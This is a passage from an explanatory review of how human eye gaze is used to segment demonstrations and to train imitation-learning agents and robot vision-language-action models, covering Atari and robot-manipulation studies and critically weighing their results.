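| Video | Non-local | 86.95% | 87.63% |
| Video | Compact generalized | 82.42% | 88.88% |
| Kinesthetic | Non-local | 61.95% | 62.71% |
| Kinesthetic | Compact generalized | 63.00% | 64.11% |

The abstract's claim that gaze improves subtask classification by "up to 6%" is based on the compact generalized network with video demonstrations. In the other three comparisons, gaze added about one percentage point or less. Part of the larger gain only made up for a lower starting point, because without gaze that network scored 4.5 points below the simpler one. The best result with gaze is 1.9 points higher than the best result without it.

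Gaze may have helped so little because of how the researchers added it. They attached the two gaze coordinates just before the network's last layer, after the network had reduced the picture to a list of features. At that stage, the coordinates can make "pouring" more or less likely when the teacher looks towards the left of the picture, but the network cannot use them to identify the object there, such as a red bowl. Gaze was informative because it showed which object the teacher was looking at, so the small gains are weak evidence about what gaze could contribute to this task.

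### Dividing demonstrations where the gaze moves

Later researchers have used gaze to divide demonstrations more directly, by cutting the recording wherever the gaze moves to a new place. This looked unpromising in the Texas data because the most-watched object changed at only about a quarter of the real boundaries between actions. Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) got much cleaner results at the University of Tokyo, reported in *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*. Their operators controlled a two-armed robot remotely and saw its surroundings through a headset with a built-in eye tracker.

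The method first replaces each gaze position with the median position within about a second on either side, which removes brief glances elsewhere. It then marks a boundary wherever the smoothed gaze jumps by more than a threshold. Finally, it finds the most common number of segments across all demonstrations of a task and, for each demonstration with a different number, adjusts the threshold 1% at a time until the number matches.

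The group tried this on 280 demonstrations of three tasks: wrapping a sweet in a handkerchief, moving a flask on a stand and taking the cap off a bottle. The method divided only one demonstration differently from the majority, because the operator had looked at the flask's destination before grasping the flask. Without the final adjustment, it divided 47 differently. The full method also required a change in the image around the gaze point, but this was unnecessary. Gaze position alone gave the same single failure with the adjustment, and 29 failures rather than 47 without it.

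Part of the improvement over the Texas result comes from counting reaching for an object and grasping it as one subtask, so the method doesn't need to find a boundary that gaze doesn't reveal. The test also measured whether the divisions agreed with each other, and the adjustment forces them to have the same number of subtasks. The boundaries look sensible, since each new subtask began as the robot started towards the next object. But one of the researchers recorded the demonstrations for two of the three tasks, and people unfamiliar with the method may move their eyes less neatly. Ishida and colleagues' finding that the demonstration device affects gaze is also a reason to test the method on other equipment.

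The adjustment also assumes that everyone does the task in the same steps. Takizawa and colleagues point out that one person may hold a cup while pouring water into it and another may not. Forcing recordings of both people into the same number of segments would create a false boundary or remove a real one.

The Tokyo group then trained a robot on the divided demonstrations. Takizawa, Karino and colleagues (2025) present GazeBot in *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck*. GazeBot splits each subtask again, into a reaching movement and a more delicate action near the object. To find the dividing point, they train a model to predict the robot's movements from only the small region of space around the gaze. The model predicts poorly while the hand is outside that region and better once the hand is inside it.

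GazeBot then learns where the hand should be at the dividing point as an offset from the gaze position. If the object moves, the hand's target moves with it, much as the ladle should move with the plate. The robot does not need a human's gaze after training, because a separate network learns to predict where the operator would have looked. GazeBot succeeded more often than conventional imitation-learning systems when objects were in positions that did not appear in the demonstrations. This comparison does not show how much the gaze-based division contributed, because GazeBot also differs from those systems in how it represents objects and plans its reach.

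The same idea can help a person repeat someone else's task. *Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration* (Sarch, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, 2025) describes MICA, an assistant that answers questions about a recorded demonstration. MICA tracks the objects the demonstrator looks at and starts a new segment when that set of objects changes substantially. A vision-language model then picks three frames from each segment and writes a caption, with the gaze point drawn on the frames.

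Ten people provided 415 questions and 32 demonstrations of tidying, shopping and morning routines. A language model graded the answers, giving half marks for partly correct ones. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, MICA scored 55.4% using gaze, 59.4% using speech and 62.2% using both. Retrieving similar-looking frames without gaze or speech scored 48.4%. Gaze helped most where speech was vague. When one shopper said only "I'm going to need this one", the gaze version correctly listed the hammer, drill and tape measure, while the speech version left out key tools. But speech had an advantage in this test because the researchers had asked the demonstrators to explain their intentions aloud.

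MICA uses gaze both to divide the recording and to mark what the demonstrator was looking at. Sarch and colleagues did not test the two uses separately, so the marker alone might account for the gain. The gain also nearly disappeared with the smaller GPT-4o mini, which scored 41.0% with gaze and 40.7% with similar-looking frames.

Better video models may make gaze less necessary for dividing demonstrations. *GazeVLA* (2026), a system that learns robot manipulation from first-person videos of people, uses recorded gaze to model intention, but it uses a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to find the boundaries between actions. The raw gaze was also noisy enough to harm training, so *GazeVLA* uses it only after filtering out rapid eye movements and grouping neighbouring gaze points into stable fixations.

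## Does gaze make neural networks better at learning from people?

The gaze term in the ladle experiment needed a list of objects so that the program could compare how long the teacher had looked at each one. A neural network that learns from raw images has no such list. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead used gaze to train such networks, penalising them when they ignored parts of the picture that the demonstrator had looked at. The demonstrators were playing Atari games rather than teaching a robot. Short and Niekum were co-authors, but Thomaz was not.

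### The coverage-based gaze loss

The simplest learner in the paper is behavioural cloning. The network receives a game screen and predicts which of 18 joystick actions the player took. A number called the loss measures how wrong it was, and training adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. Saran and colleagues added a second term to it:

loss = (1 − α) × (−log π(a | s)) + α × CGL

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the player's action a on screen s, and α sets how much gaze counts. CGL is the coverage-based gaze loss:

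CGL = sum over all cells of g × log(g ÷ f)

The maps g and f both cover the picture, and the values in each add up to 1. g shows how much the player looked at each cell, and f shows how strongly the network's last convolutional layer, the last stage with a spatial layout, responds to that cell.

Where the player did not look, g is 0 and the cell adds nothing to the sum. The loss penalises a network for ignoring what the player looked at, but the group did not intend it to penalise responses to anything else, because people also act on things they remember without looking at them. In the game Breakout, a skilled program trained by reinforcement learning also responded to more of the screen than people looked at.

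The formula only partly achieves this. Since f has to add up to 1, a response elsewhere leaves less for the places the player looked at. If the player looks only at the ball, while the network responds equally to the ball and the paddle, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. The penalty is larger, 1.61, if the player looks equally at both and the network puts 99% of its response on the ball. The loss is lopsided, but it reaches zero only when the network's map matches the gaze map exactly.

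The network needs gaze only during training and afterwards plays from the screen alone. An earlier method, AGIL (attention-guided imitation learning), feeds a gaze map into a second pathway of the network, so it needs a gaze predictor while playing. To keep the comparison consistent, Saran and colleagues used predicted gaze for their method too, taking the maps from a separate network trained on the players' recorded gaze.

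### Twenty Atari games

The recordings came from a public collection in which four people played while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players, unlike a person pouring pasta, had time to look at everything that mattered.

The group tested two other learners. Behavioural cloning from observation receives the game screens but not the player's actions. It first plays by itself to learn what each action does, uses this to guess what the player did, and then imitates the guesses. T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, receives demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives the better ones a higher total reward. A reinforcement learning program then trains on that reward function.

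The full version of *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) lists the score for every game, which makes it possible to see how much each average owes to a single one:

| Learner | Demonstrations | Average gain from gaze | Game with the largest gain | Average without that game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 15 minutes | 95.1% | Montezuma's Revenge (100 → 1,200 points) | 42% |
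| Cloning from observation | 300 minutes | 343.6% | Centipede (184 → 8,391 points) | 101% |
| T-REX | 30 minutes | 390.4% | Frostbite (1 → 37 points) | about 178% |

The result for behavioural cloning is the most convincing of the three. Gaze improved scores in 19 of the 20 games, with a median gain of 47%. AGIL gained 10.1% on average from the same 15 minutes, with a median of 8%. The behavioural cloning result calls for some caution because the group chose α by trying seven values, while plain cloning had no such setting to tune. When scores vary by chance, the best of seven attempts tends to beat a single one.

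The T-REX average is much less reliable, with a standard error of 203.5 percentage points. A rise from 1 point to 37 in Frostbite counts as a gain of over 3,500%, although plain behavioural cloning scored 1,628. Some other gains were substantial. In Breakout, the score rose from 46 to 387. When the researchers blurred small parts of the screen to see which ones affected the network's output, the version trained with gaze turned out to depend on the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, people in effect looked at two places at once, but the network picked up only one of them, and its score fell from 967 to 577.

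AGIL's second pathway makes the network bigger, which could explain some of its gains. To test this, the group retrained the network with the ordinary picture in place of the gaze-filtered one. This version gained 28.4% with 300 minutes of demonstrations, more than half of AGIL's 52.3%, but only 1.0% with 15 minutes. The coverage-based gaze loss adds no parameters, so network size can't explain its results.

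The other control replaced the gaze maps with maps of what had just moved on the screen. In cloning from observation with 300 minutes of data, the motion maps improved performance by 212.9% and the gaze maps by 343.6%. Saran and colleagues conclude that gaze contains more information than motion does, but the difference comes entirely from one game, Centipede. Without Centipede, the improvement was 108% with motion maps and 101% with gaze maps.

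In Name This Game, the gaze and motion versions of cloning from observation both scored exactly 2,770 points in all 30 test games, whether they had trained on 15 minutes or 300. Most likely, they had learned to repeat the same actions regardless of what was on the screen. The results for cloning from observation therefore provide little evidence for or against the use of gaze.

### Copying the wrong cue

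The program that attributed a driver's slowing to a free parking space made an error called causal confusion. It relied on a cue that accompanied the action instead of the one that caused it. The misleading cue can also be a result of the action. For example, a dashboard brake light is on in every picture of the driver braking, so a network can learn to brake only when the light is on, and then it never starts braking.

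Saran and colleagues created a misleading cue of this kind by printing the player's previous action on the game screen. Players often repeat an action for several frames, so the printed action predicts the next one well during training but is useless for choosing actions during play. Scores fell by an average of 47.8% for plain cloning and 34.0% for cloning with gaze. Again, much of the gap comes from one game, Enduro, where the score with gaze rose from 4.2 to 8.3. That counts as a 98% improvement, although both scores are terrible. Without Enduro, the average falls are 47% for plain cloning and 41% for cloning with gaze.

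*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a stricter loss. The loss is the squared difference between the network's map and the gaze map, so it also penalizes the network for responding to places the player ignored. Its gaze maps also include fainter traces of where the player looked shortly before and after each frame.

Plain cloning had done poorly on the older collection, possibly because the players were not very good, so the group recorded 1,160 minutes of new demonstrations over 15 games. They trained eight networks for each method on each game. The table gives average gains over plain cloning. OREO, which uses no gaze, hides whole objects at random during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

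| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action shown on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based gaze loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The 2021 loss improved performance very little here. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had an interest in beating it, but they searched for good settings for every method, and their eight training runs make a lucky result less likely. Gaze may also have helped less because their demonstrations were longer and perhaps better. Either way, the 95% figure looks specific to the original data and set-up.

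In ordinary games, OREO, which hides objects at random, worked as well as GABRIL, which uses gaze from an eye tracker. Gaze had a clear advantage only when the screen contained a misleading cue, which is where the theory predicts it would help. GABRIL also did better than the 2021 loss, but this may not be because it penalises attention to places the person didn't look, since the two also differ in how they combine gaze over time.

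### Twelve thousand robot demonstrations

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements. In these models, attention weights determine how much each patch of the picture counts. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) applied a penalty to these weights with essentially the same formula as the coverage-based gaze loss. They had no recorded gaze and instead used a model's predictions of where a person would look. On a set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

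The follow-up, *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), used real gaze. Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by operating a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen with an eye tracker. The screen showed one of three cameras at a time, so the researchers calculated where each gaze point would fall in the other two images.

They then compared models trained with and without the gaze penalty on 18 real tasks, testing each kind 100 times per task. The penalty raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%. Success improved on every task, by between 3 percentage points (hammering a nail) and 25 (putting a cup on a plate). In half of the attempts, they moved objects, changed their appearance or added new ones. Gaze helped about as much in these attempts (10 points) as in the familiar set-up (11 points). If it worked mainly by preventing causal confusion,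 we would expect a bigger gain when the surroundings changed.

Further tests on six of the tasks show that the gain depended on the weight of the gaze penalty. The average success rate was 59.5% without gaze and 73.5% with a very weak penalty, weighted at 0.001. It fell to 58.0% at a weight of 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. The strong penalty presumably forces the model to match human gaze even when this makes its movements less accurate.

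The second test replaced the recorded gaze with other maps. Spreading the target evenly over the picture gave 49.5%, and concentrating it in the centre gave 55.5%, so guiding attention with an arbitrary map does harm. Gaze predicted by an existing model gave 67.2%. Predicted gaze therefore provided more than half of the benefit without an eye tracker, though real gaze did better on all six tasks.

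### When gaze makes a robot worse

Ishida and colleagues, at Toyota and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, got a very different result when people operated a robot. Eight people each moved a fork or spoon to a cup or knife rest in four ways: with their own hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a "leader" arm held directly, and with the full leader-follower system, in which a second arm copies the leader at a distance.

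For each attempt, the researchers calculated the average distance in the picture from the person's gaze to the goal and to the hand or gripper. The goal was the fork or spoon during picking and its destination during placing. An attempt counted as 1 if the gaze was closer to the goal on average, and otherwise as 0. A device's score is the share of its attempts that counted as 1. This score ignores how much closer the gaze was, but it is simple and does not depend on how long an attempt takes.

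The leader-follower system scored significantly lower than people's own hands in both picking and placing. This fits the Texas finding that gaze is less orderly when teachers move a robot's arm. Telling people to look at the objects raised the scores, so a brief instruction may fix part of the problem.

The group then tested how this affects a robot. They trained a gaze predictor for each device and ran all four on the same leader-follower demonstrations, so only the source of the gaze differed. During training, the image stayed clear around the predicted gaze point and blended into fractal patterns further away. Each success rate below comes from 16 attempts at putting a fork in a cup.

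| Source of gaze | Picking | Placing | Picking, with distracting objects | Placing, with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Own hands | 75.0% | 100% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader-follower | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 18.8% |

The rise from 43.8% to 75.0% reflects 12 successes against 7, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The results with distracting objects (11 successes against 3) and the drop to zero with leader-follower gaze are stronger evidence.

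### Why did teleoperators' gaze help in one study and hurt in the other?

GazeAct and the Toyota study both used a robot system called ALOHA, so the arms are unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is what the operators saw. In the Toyota study they watched the robot directly from a distance. In GazeAct they watched through its cameras and could switch to a camera on either wrist. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the gripper stays in roughly the same part of the picture while the object comes towards it, and the operator probably has less need to look back and forth between them.

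The screen also meant that GazeAct's gaze points were already positions in one of the images the robot would learn from. Toyota's gaze predictors were trained on video from the person's eye tracker, then had to work on images from the robot's camera. For leader-follower operators, the eye-tracker video showed the robot from a distance. Some of the collapse may therefore reflect bad predictions rather than uninformative gaze. Ishida and colleagues also suggest that gaze spread over several things is harder to predict.

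How gaze was used in training probably mattered at least as much. If the predicted gaze is on the gripper, Toyota's method covers the fork with a fractal pattern. This removes information the robot needs and keeps a clear view of the gripper, whose position is already available from the robot's joint readings. GazeAct leaves the image intact and adds a penalty so weak that a misplaced gaze point does little harm.

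A third study supports the idea that the training method matters. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded the gaze of operators wearing virtual-reality headsets and drew it as a crosshair on the images from the robot's head camera. At run time, a small network predicts where the crosshair should go. Average success on six two-handed tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. When the group instead used the same gaze data to compute a penalty on attention, as Pani and Yang had, average success reached only 33.3%, and success fell on two tasks, clearing a table and folding a towel. The group kept Pani and Yang's penalty weight without retuning it, which may have put this method at a disadvantage.

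The crosshair also showed what kind of information gaze adds. In a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball, marking the ball's current position gave 12% success, no better than the 14% without any mark. Predicted gaze gave 52%, apparently because people look ahead to where the ball is going. Marking the ball's calculated position half a second later gave 38%, and with 50 attempts each, that is too close to 52% to be sure gaze was better. (*Gaze2Act* also marks gaze on the robot's picture, but uses it live, as a command.)

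None of these studies varied the operator's view and the training method separately. Training one robot on Toyota's leader-follower gaze with a weak penalty, and another on GazeAct's gaze with the fractal patterns, would show whether the view or the training method made the difference.
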